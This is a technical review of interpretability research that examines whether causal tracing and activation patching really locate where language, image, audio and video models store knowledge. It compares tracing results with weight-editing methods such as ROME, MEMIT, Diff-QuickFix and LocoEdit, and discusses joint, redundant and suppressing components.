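Audio diffusion models look more localised than image generators. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, used pairs of prompts that differ in one musical concept, such as a male or female voice, a violin or a trumpet, or a slow or fast tempo. One cross-attention layer gets keys and values from the prompt with the concept $c$, and the rest get the alternative $\tilde{c}$. With $s$ for the match between the music and the name of the concept, the impact of layer $l$ is

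$$I(l,c) = \frac{s(l \leftarrow c,\ \text{rest} \leftarrow \tilde{c}) - s(\text{all} \leftarrow \tilde{c})}{s(\text{all} \leftarrow c) - s(\text{all} \leftarrow \tilde{c})}$$

This is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, the same ratio that Hase and colleagues used for facts. Unlike CLIP-Score cut-offs, it puts the result on a scale.

The researchers averaged the impact over all concepts and kept the layers that reached 0.10. In AudioLDM2, a UNet, these were layers 45 to 51 of 64. In the two transformers, they were layers 12 to 14 of 24 (Stable Audio Open) and layers 7 and 8 of 24 (Ace-Step). The researchers call these layers a "semantic bottleneck" and note that the same ones serve voices, instruments, tempo and genre, whereas studies of image generators had mostly found different layers for different attributes.

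Averaging across concepts somewhat favours that conclusion. With about a dozen concepts, a layer that fully controlled one and had no effect on the others would average about 0.08 and fall below the threshold. The threshold is also low, since a layer can pass by recovering a tenth of the effect.

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues also tested the layers they had not selected, which most localisation studies do not do. For each concept, they computed a "steering vector", the average difference between a layer's outputs for prompts with and without the concept, and added it to the layer's output while the model generated music. They compared steering all cross-attention layers, only the selected ones, and all except the selected ones. Steering only the selected layers made the concept strongest for a given amount of change to the rest of the music. Steering only the other layers (57 of 64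 in AudioLDM2, 21 of 24 in Stable Audio Open and 22 of 24 in Ace-Step) had little effect, and for female vocals it sometimes made the music match the concept less well.

That supports a bottleneck much more strongly than the impact scores alone, because it shows that the unselected cross-attention layers can't introduce the concept even when they all act together. But every version of the experiment steers only cross-attention layers, and the self-attention and feedforward layers presumably turn "trumpet" into a sound. The benefit also depended on the kind of intervention. Concept Sliders, which trains small changes to the weights, did 21% to 25% worse when the researchers confined it to the same layers in Ace-Step.

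### Video generators

Some research on video generators resembles the work on images. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) describes a method that learns which layer of a text-to-video model to intervene on in order to suppress a concept. By the end of training, the method put over 90% of its weight on one layer and less than 5% on the next. With an intervention on that layer alone, the model still generated the unwanted concept 11.1% of the time, compared with 13.9% to 30.1% when the intervention also acted on the second layer. This shows that one layer is the best place for this intervention. It is weaker evidence about where the concept is, because two interventions at once may interfere with each other, which is also the paper's explanation.

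*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) looks for cross-attention heads that plan the motion of objects. The early image traces restored a layer at every denoising step, but this paper intervenes separately on each of the first five of 50 steps, on the grounds that the model mostly plans motion then. It also limits the measurement to the part of the video that contains the object. Patching every head in turn is slow, so the paper uses attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients.

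*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tests whole transformer blocks, not just cross-attention. The researchers add noise to the output of one block at a time, scaled to the size of its activations, and measure how physically plausible the resulting video is compared with an undisturbed one from the same starting noise. They describe the method as inspired by causal tracing, but it does the reverse, damaging one part of an intact run as LocoGen does. The plausibility score comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. This may be a weakness, because noise could disrupt the activations a probe uses without making the video less plausible to a viewer.

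Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, compared cross-attention with a component outside it. They used Wan2.1, a video generator with 30 transformer blocks, and prompts such as "A person kicks another person". In every block, they set the encoded vectors for the motion verb to zero and measured how much the motion weakened, using a video version of CLIP:

| Motion | Reduction in motion score |
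|---|---|
| Push | 1.53 |
| Bite | 1.07 |
| Kick | 0.72 |
| Headbutt | 0.56 |
| Slap | 0.42 |
| Punch | −0.10 |

Pushing and biting weakened considerably, but punching didn't weaken at all, although none of the 30 blocks received the vector for the verb. One likely reason is that Wan2.1 encodes its prompts with a relative of T5. If the encoder mixes information from the whole prompt into each token's vector, the vectors for "person" and "another" may contain enough about the punch for the model to generate it. Zeroing one word's vector would then leave some of the information about that word in place, and a layer could score low only because the information reached it through another word's vector.

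The component outside cross-attention was the temporal positional encoding, which marks where each frame belongs in time. Liu and Zhang scaled it down to zero, so all frames shared one position. The videos became almost still, losing the kick as well as the movement of the camera and background. They conclude that this encoding supports motion in general and does not encode any particular action, though they judged the videos by eye and report no scores for this test. Every kick in Wan2.1 depends on the encoding, and a search of only the cross-attention layers could not have found that dependence.

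## Whether editing the traced layers confirms that they store the knowledge

Causal tracing changes activations during a single run, not the model's weights. To find out whether a layer stores a fact, researchers have to edit that layer's weights. If the layer stores the fact, only editing that layer should change it. Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that checked a claim about location by intervening at the suggested place. A successful edit there can't confirm storage by itself, because the same edit might also work in other layers.

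### ROME: writing a new fact into one MLP

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their hypothesis about the middle MLPs. ROME treats an MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix is a key, which might identify the Space Needle, and the vector that leaves it is a value, which might include "Seattle". To move the tower to Paris, ROME has to make the matrix return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the problem is

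$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

and the solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

with $C = KK^T$. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator cancels. The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. Nobody can list every key the model learned, so the researchers estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

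ROME finds the key and the value separately:

- **The key.** The model reads the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and the program averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the last subject token.
- **The value.** Gradient descent searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.

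ROME's search for the value runs through all the later layers, so it finds whatever vector, added at this layer, makes the rest of the network output "Paris", rather than finding a stored "Seattle" and overwriting it.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements. Using 7,500 of these statements, they measured how often GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer after an edit, both on the original prompt and on rewordings. They also checked whether the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

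| Edit | New answer on the original prompt (%) | New answer on rewordings (%) | True answer for similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was just as good at producing the new answer, so ROME's success at this is no evidence for its account of memory. ROME stands out because its edits carried over to rewordings without spreading much to other subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, its original (wrong) answer. After limited fine-tuning, the model called Millikan a biologist.

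ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. If the model used a single record of the fact for both sentences, one edit should have been enough, so ROME seems to alter the path from a name to an answer.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to where the traces of MLP outputs peaked, in a window centred on layer 17. The researchers took this as confirmation that the traced MLPs store the facts.

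The match is good evidence on average, but the result about position has a simpler explanation. At "Space", the model hasn't yet processed "Needle", so a key taken there would also match "Space Shuttle", and the edit would spread to the wrong subjects. Any method that depends on recognising the subject should work best once the whole name is available, wherever the model stores its facts.

### MEMIT: one fact across six layers

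MEMIT, the later method for editing many facts at once, spreads each new fact across the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, the range that the freezing test had picked out. Meng and colleagues first search for a hidden state $z$ at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. They then edit the layers in order. At layer $l$, the edit aims to add

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(8)}}{8 - l + 1}$$

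to the MLP's output, where $h^{(8)}$ is the current state at layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap. The program then runs the model again, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer ends up contributing about the same amount.

Within a layer, the change to the weights is

$$\Delta = RK_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys for the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the wanted and current outputs. $C_0$ represents the existing keys, with a weight that sets how strongly the edit preserves their outputs. ROME forces an exact match for one fact, whereas this formula balances fitting all the new facts against preserving the old ones.

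After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of rewordings, and kept the true answer for 73.7% of similar subjects. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, all three figures were about 50%. ROME's performance had already begun to degrade at 32 edits. Single ROME edits to GPT-J, however, succeeded 99.9% of the time, and ROME generalised slightly better than MEMIT when there were few edits.

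MEMIT is a clear practical improvement, but it weakens the evidence about how models store facts. Researchers can insert a new fact into GPT-J by editing one MLP or by dividing the edit among six, so the success of either edit doesn't show how the model stored the original fact.

### Diff-QuickFix: editing the text encoder of Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion's text encoder at its single causal state. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, which is the last matrix the layer applies before adding its result to a token's running total.

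To remove Van Gogh's style, they pair captions that name him with replacement captions that don't. For pair $i$, the key $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the output matrix at the last subject token of the original caption. The value $v_i$ is what the unedited matrix produces for the replacement. With the keys as the columns of $K$, the values as the columns of $V$, and $W$ for the original output matrix, the method solves

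$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 + \lambda \|\hat{W} - W\|^2$$

The first term makes the layer treat the original caption like the replacement, and the second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. A larger $\lambda$ gives a more cautious edit. Because the problem is linear, it has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = (\lambda W + VK^T)(\lambda I + KK^T)^{-1}$$

We can rewrite this as

$$\hat{W} = W + (V - WK)K^T(\lambda I + KK^T)^{-1}$$

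which is MEMIT's formula with $\lambda I$ in place of $C_0$. So the two methods use nearly the same algebra, but they get their target values differently. ROME and MEMIT search for a vector that produces the wanted answer. Diff-QuickFix copies a vector that the layer already produces for another caption.

An edit takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues removed 50 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion, and in their examples, removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact. They also changed the model's US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. This edit moved the CLIP-Scores by 0.05 to 0.07.

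As a control, they applied the same edit to the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder, numbered 1 to 11. Only the edit to the first layer, number 0, worked. For each of the others, the CLIP-Score for the original attribute, averaged over objects, styles and facts, stayed high, and the pictures looked much like those of the unedited model.

This is the best match between tracing and editing in any of these studies. The edit leaves the word vector for "Gogh" in the running total, because attention only adds to it, but the style still disappears. This suggests that later layers don't make up for the loss of what the first one adds.

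But the edit changes what a name refers to without changing the model's knowledge of the original referent. After the update, the phrase "President of the US" produces vectors more like those for Joe Biden. The weights used to draw Donald Trump's face are presumably still in the UNet, which Diff-QuickFix doesn't change. The result shows that the first layer affects how the model interprets a phrase, but not that the layer stores anyone's appearance.

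### LocoEdit: editing the layers that receive the prompt

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* pairs the prompt-swapping search, LocoGen, with an editing method, LocoEdit. LocoEdit makes a similar change in the UNet, adjusting the key and value matrices of the controlling layers so that the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" has the effect of "a house in the style of a painting".

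Let each row of $X_{orig}$ be the encoded last subject token of a caption with the attribute, and each row of $X_{target}$ the same for its counterpart. For a key matrix with original weights $W'$, LocoEdit solves

$$\min_{W} \|X_{orig}W - X_{target}W'\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W - W'\|_2^2$$

and the solution is

$$W = (X_{orig}^T X_{orig} + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_{orig}^T X_{target}W' + \lambda W')$$

The value matrices get the same treatment. Like Diff-QuickFix, LocoEdit copies its targets from the response to another caption.

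The edits worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. Style edits lowered the CLIP-Score more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in the other two, while updates to facts worked about equally well in all four. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also report that editing only the controlling layers works better than editing all the layers. This supports small edits in general, but comparing the controlling layers with equally small groups of other layers would better test whether the controlling layers store the knowledge.

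LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, even though swapping the prompt in the layers LocoGen had found did change the picture. The researchers attribute this failure to the T5 encoder's two-way attention, which leaves essential information about the attribute in the vectors of later tokens, while the edit remaps only the last subject token. If they are right, the layers were suitable, but the edit changed too few tokens. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

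In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit removes a style by changing two of the UNet's cross-attention layers, a type that tracing had mostly not identified, without changing the text encoder. So although Diff-QuickFix failed at 11 other attention layers in the text encoder, editing does work outside the traced layer elsewhere in the model.

### Editing success in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues compared traces with edits only after averaging over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them one fact at a time, to test whether a fact is easiest to edit in the layer where tracing locates it. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, the traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

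For each fact, they restored five MLP outputs at a time and kept the largest effect at any token, which gave one tracing score per layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, from the first to the last. Their measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{edited}}[o_{false}] - \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}[o_{false}]}{1 - \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}[o_{false}]}$$

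At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing score and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers also used regression to explain the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer for ROME to edit explained 94.7% of the variation, the fact's tracing score explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Adding the tracing score therefore explained only 0.1 percentage points more than the edit layer alone.

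ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But this ceiling can't fully explain why tracing added so little. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to predict, and tracing still added only 0.2 points. For ROME's success on rewordings, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points.

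If ROME can replace a fact at almost any layer, then its success at the traced layer can't show that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues considered whether inserting a false answer was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. They tried four variants of the edit, each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the correct answer is "Spain".

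| Editing task | Aim | Most that tracing added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

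Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which closely resembles the tracing experiment but has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early or middle MLP would have worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for traces at the last subject token alone. Setting MLP outputs to zero in an intact run predicted editing success no better than restoring them in a damaged one. To test whether the result arose because most facts are spread over so many layers that every edit affects part of them, the researchers repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, the trace added 0.2 points.

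Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the running total. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could hold a given fact. Meng and colleagues relied on the idea that exchanging layers does a transformer little harm, but Hase and colleagues say that exchanging them arbitrarily does great damage. Both groups appear to cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT, so the disagreement may be about how far apart the exchanged layers are.

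### Why the text encoder seems to behave differently

Edits worked at almost every layer in GPT-J, but at only one of the 12 attention layers in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. This could be because knowledge is more localised in the text encoder, but the two studies also used very different edits.

Diff-QuickFix copies the layer's normal output for a replacement caption. By the sixth layer, the first five have already added information about the painter to the running total at "Gogh", and replacing one attention output with its neutral version leaves that information in place. ROME instead searches for a vector that produces the new answer despite everything else in the running total. An edit that strong might also work at layers 1 to 11 of the text encoder.

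Timing could also affect whether an edit works, as it may have affected the traces. An edit at the first layer of the text encoder acts before much information has spread from "Gogh" to later tokens. In GPT-J, an edit in the middle layers can still be early enough to affect what attention carries to the last token.

The studies also addressed different questions. Basu and colleagues compared layers using averages over many concepts. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, but they rejected the idea that tracing a particular fact identifies the best layer for editing it. The text encoder can't be used to test this idea, because tracing identified the same layer for every attribute.

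One could separate these explanations by searching for an optimal target vector at every MLP and attention layer of the text encoder. If edits still worked only at the first self-attention layer, that would be much stronger evidence that this layer has a special role. If they worked at many layers, the text encoder would be like GPT-J in this respect.

### Tracing and editing as different questions

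In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where a model's representations carry factual information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights best alters the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they still credit it with revealing the role of MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works best on average.

If tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, the failed correlation doesn't count against tracing, but a successful edit can't confirm a trace either. ROME's results would then show that middle MLPs are a good place to write facts, but the claim that the model's own facts are stored there would need separate evidence.

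In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which someone has even while asleep, from judgements that are active at a given moment. In a neural network, he places dispositional beliefs in the weights and active judgements in the activations. On this view, a trace examines something like an active judgement that the Space Needle is in Seattle, while an edit changes the lasting disposition to make that judgement.

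Chalmers also argues that causal tracing relies almost entirely on "use", meaning an activation's effects later in the network, rather than on its correlation with a fact in the world, to decide what it represents. An activation counts as representing the Eiffel Tower's location because it leads to the output "Paris". Tracing doesn't test whether the same pattern appears whenever the tower's location is relevant. The method is therefore open to the problem found in the UNet, where an activation can restore a style even if its layer doesn't contain what the model learned about that style.

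He also raises two practical limits. Tracing handles one chosen fact at a time and needs many runs for each, so it can't produce an open-ended list of what a model believes. The representations it finds also seem fragile. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may advise people to fly to Rome to see it, yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't lead to "The Eiffel Tower". Models also handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If the edit had changed a belief about the tower itself, the result should depend less on whether the prompt starts with the tower or with Rome, and less on the choice of word.

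### Choosing layers to edit in 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers for editing. *Moir* (2026), a study of knowledge editing across subject areas, traced three kinds of language model, each before and after instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests). It then used MEMIT to edit the neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, instruction tuning moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14, so a layer chosen for one version of a model may be a poor choice for another.

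The traced layer also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, gives traces for several phrasings of the same fact:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
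| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

These are only a few examples, but a storage location shouldn't move by eight layers when the sentence changes. The variation makes more sense if a trace finds where a particular run uses the information. This variation would matter little for a method like ROME, which works at most layers, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify the one layer that holds a fact.

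*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J, expressed as formulas, descriptions in words and worked instances. The effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances. The proposed method edits both groups of layers. The traces are evidence that the model processes these forms differently, but the prompts for formulas and instances also differ in many ways besides the form of the rule.

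Using a trace to choose layers may bring only a small benefit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing traced layers with editing the last three layers of Gemma3, a model that takes text and images. The edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with traced layers and 94.8% with the last three. Traced layers did better on one of two generalisation scores (75.0 against 70.9) but worse on one of two measures of how well other knowledge was preserved (17.4 against 19.8). *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to choose layers, citing Hase and colleagues and later work, which both found that tracing scores predict editing success poorly.

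Tracing scores can match editing success much more closely in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two language models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In both models, tracing, gradients and MLP knockouts identified the same layers and tokens as important for recall. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success were also almost perfectly correlated across layers, at 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had dropped.

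The 0.98 correlation in LLaDA is between profiles across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts within a layer, so it doesn't contradict their near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Dream provides better evidence about storage, because three ways of locating recall agreed there, yet edits also succeeded far outside the layers they identified. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by testing edits at different layers and token positions.

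## What restoring one layer does not show about the others

Causal tracing identifies layers that can each restore an output. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, object that these layers account for only part of what the network does. They write that earlier studies used tracing to find the layers that store knowledge "without showing how other layers contribute to the target concept". They also argue that a layer is too coarse a unit, because the weights inside it may have different roles.

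The objection about other layers applies to both image generators and language models, but researchers have tested it far more thoroughly in language models. Nguyen and colleagues don't derive the objection, but a short calculation shows where it comes from.

### A score with four parts

Suppose that four parts of a network, A, B, C and D, determine how well the output matches the prompt:

$$S = 4AB + 3C - 2D$$

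Each part equals 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the clean score is 5 and the corrupted score is 0. A and B add 4, but only when both are working. C adds 3 by itself, and D subtracts 2. Testing the parts one at a time gives these changes in the score:

| Part | Restored in the corrupted run | Removed from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 |
| B | 0 | −4 |
| C | +3 | −3 |
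| D | −2 | +2 |

A causal trace measures only the restorations, so C would look like the only part that matters, even though removing either A or B hurts the model more than removing C. If the researchers kept only parts that scored above a cut-off, as Basu and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion, they would also discard D and miss that it works against the output.

The two runs differ by 5 points, but the restorations sum to 1 and the removals to a net loss of 9. A and B produce 4 of the points only when both are present, so the restorations leave those points out and the removals count them twice. Experiments on single parts cannot determine how to divide the 4 points between A and B.

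Restoring A and B together would give 4 and reveal the pair, but the researchers would have to know which two parts to restore. The 70 layers of Stable Diffusion's UNet form 2,415 pairs. Testing every pair on the 1,344 captions that Basu and colleagues wrote would take more than 3.2 million pictures. Restoring windows of neighbouring layers together takes fewer tests, but it misses any pair whose layers are far apart.

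### Redundant parts and chains

Single restorations can also make parts look alike when they work quite differently. Take two redundant parts, E and F, either of which is enough for the full score:

$$S = 5\max(E, F)$$

Restoring either part brings the whole score back. Removing either one costs nothing, because the other is still there.

In a chain, the network computes H from G and the score from H. Restoring G brings back the full score because the network then computes a clean H. Restoring H also brings it back, even though G remains corrupted. But removing either one destroys the score. A trace would give the same result for the chain as for the redundant pair, because in both cases restoring either part brings back the full score.

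If the parts of an image generator that produce a style form a chain, each depending on the one before it, a developer can delete the style by disabling any one of them. If the parts are redundant, disabling one does nothing, and the developer has to find them all.

| How the parts work | Restoring one part | Removing one part |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly | Nothing returns | The whole joint contribution disappears |
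| Redundantly | Everything returns | Nothing changes |
| In a chain | Everything returns | Everything disappears |
| By suppressing the output | The score falls | The score rises |

Restoring one part at a time can't distinguish a part that works jointly with another from a part that does nothing. Similarly, removing one part at a time can't distinguish a redundant part from one that does nothing. In simple cases, running both tests shows whether a part works alone, works jointly with another, is redundant, or does nothing, but real networks mix these patterns.

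### Sufficient and necessary activations

According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. They stress that neither result implies the other.

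One example is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the probability of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, and restoring the vector for "Peace" has no effect because "Nobel" is missing. Only restoring the neuron's activation raises the probability of "Prize". Corrupting the parts of an intact model one at a time identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words.

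The neuron passes the restoration test because its clean value already contains the result of every earlier step. In a normal run, the neuron depends on the head, so passing the test does not show that the neuron alone stores the phrase.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, likewise notes that restoration finds activations that are sufficient even when redundancy makes them unnecessary. The tests for sufficiency and necessity are easy to confuse, and one of the review's captions reverses them. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, treats the tests as separate measurements. It has one mode for necessity (the default), one for sufficiency and a third that sets a component to zero.

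The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the activation. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" contain several kinds of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it is about the Colosseum and that it states a location. Setting an activation to zero removes all of this information, so a layer could seem necessary for the answer "Rome" when the model only needs it to process English. Replacing the activation with one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the rest.

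To check that a group of components accounts for a behaviour, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside the group and seeing whether the behaviour survives. This test is much stricter than a causal trace, because later layers outside the group can no longer add to the result.

### What attention adds to a fact

Meng and colleagues proposed that, in factual recall, the middle MLPs supply the subject's properties and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined this process mainly by removing parts of the model's computation. The study used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

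Their main method, attention knockout, stops one token from drawing on another. A model computes its attention weights by applying a softmax to scores, so setting a score to minus infinity makes the corresponding weight exactly zero. The researchers blocked the last token's access to chosen words in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, and measured the change in the answer's probability.

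Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other earlier words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation ("owned by") first and information about the subject afterwards.

A standard trace isn't designed to measure the importance of the relation, because the noise affects only the subject. The vectors for "is owned by" start out clean in both runs. Suppose the noise sets A to 0 in the sum above but leaves B at 1. Restoring A now gives 4, and restoring B gives 0 because it was never corrupted. The trace therefore attributes the whole contribution to A, even though it still depends equally on B.

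Geva and colleagues then examined how the hidden state at the last subject token changes across layers. They converted the state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, the same way the model converts its final state into a prediction. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the tokens "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark" ranked high at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

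Setting the MLP outputs at this token to zero over ten early layers reduced the share by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the role that Meng and colleagues gave to MLPs, but it locates much of the processing in layers below the peak of their traces. The two experiments measure different things, since a state can contain many words related to Iron Man without containing the answer to a particular question about him.

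The last step is to pick out the right property. Geva and colleagues converted the output of each attention layer at the last token into a ranking of tokens too, and counted an "extraction" when the model's eventual answer came first. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The rate for attention depended on what the last token could draw on:

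| What the last token could draw on | Prompts with an extraction by attention (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2 |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2 |
| Only the subject | 31.5 |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4 |

This is a case of parts working jointly, though an imperfect one. Losing either the subject or the rest of the prompt prevents more than half of the extractions, but about 30% of prompts still have an extraction.

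In these results, attention also does more than copy. Before an extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000th, so attention had to select it from many candidates, though a few answers ranked very far down could account for much of that average. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers also found an attention head whose own weights link the subject to the answer. These figures are approximate because the researchers estimated them from the word vectors, while a head normally receives the richer states that earlier layers have built. Still, they suggest that part of a fact can be stored in attention weights.

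Meng and colleagues had already found large effects from late attention, but their traces didn't reveal that it selects the answer and may also supply part of it.

Attention knockout can also miss information about the subject that moves to other tokens in earlier layers and reaches the last token through them, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once. They note that converting hidden states to words is only approximate, especially in the early layers.

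### Opposing heads and backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how the parts of a language model combine. It studies the task that Zhang and Nanda later used, in which a sentence names Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone, and GPT-2 small has to predict "Mary" as the recipient. The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56.

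They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as taking part. The main ones form a chain:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

The first two links behave much as expected if they form a chain. Giving the model false information at either link about where "John" first appeared weakened its preference for "Mary". The effect at the first link, which includes some other heads that do the same job, was at least 88% as large as at the second. Zhang and Nanda later restored the S-inhibition heads in a run with the names switched, and the full preference returned.

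When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal. Before it, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, and two others attended equally to both names.

Unlike E and F, which are both always working, these backup heads contribute mostly when the usual heads are missing. This kind of redundancy is more awkward because a removal test can be as misleading as a restoration. Anyone who relied on removal alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they do much of the copying in a normal run.

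Two other heads attend to the right name, as name movers do, but lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues corrupted what either head sends directly to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" grew considerably. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads keep the model from being too confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong. D in the worked sum therefore has a counterpart in a language model. Wang and colleagues reported it two years before Nguyen and colleagues described weights that suppress a concept in an image generator.

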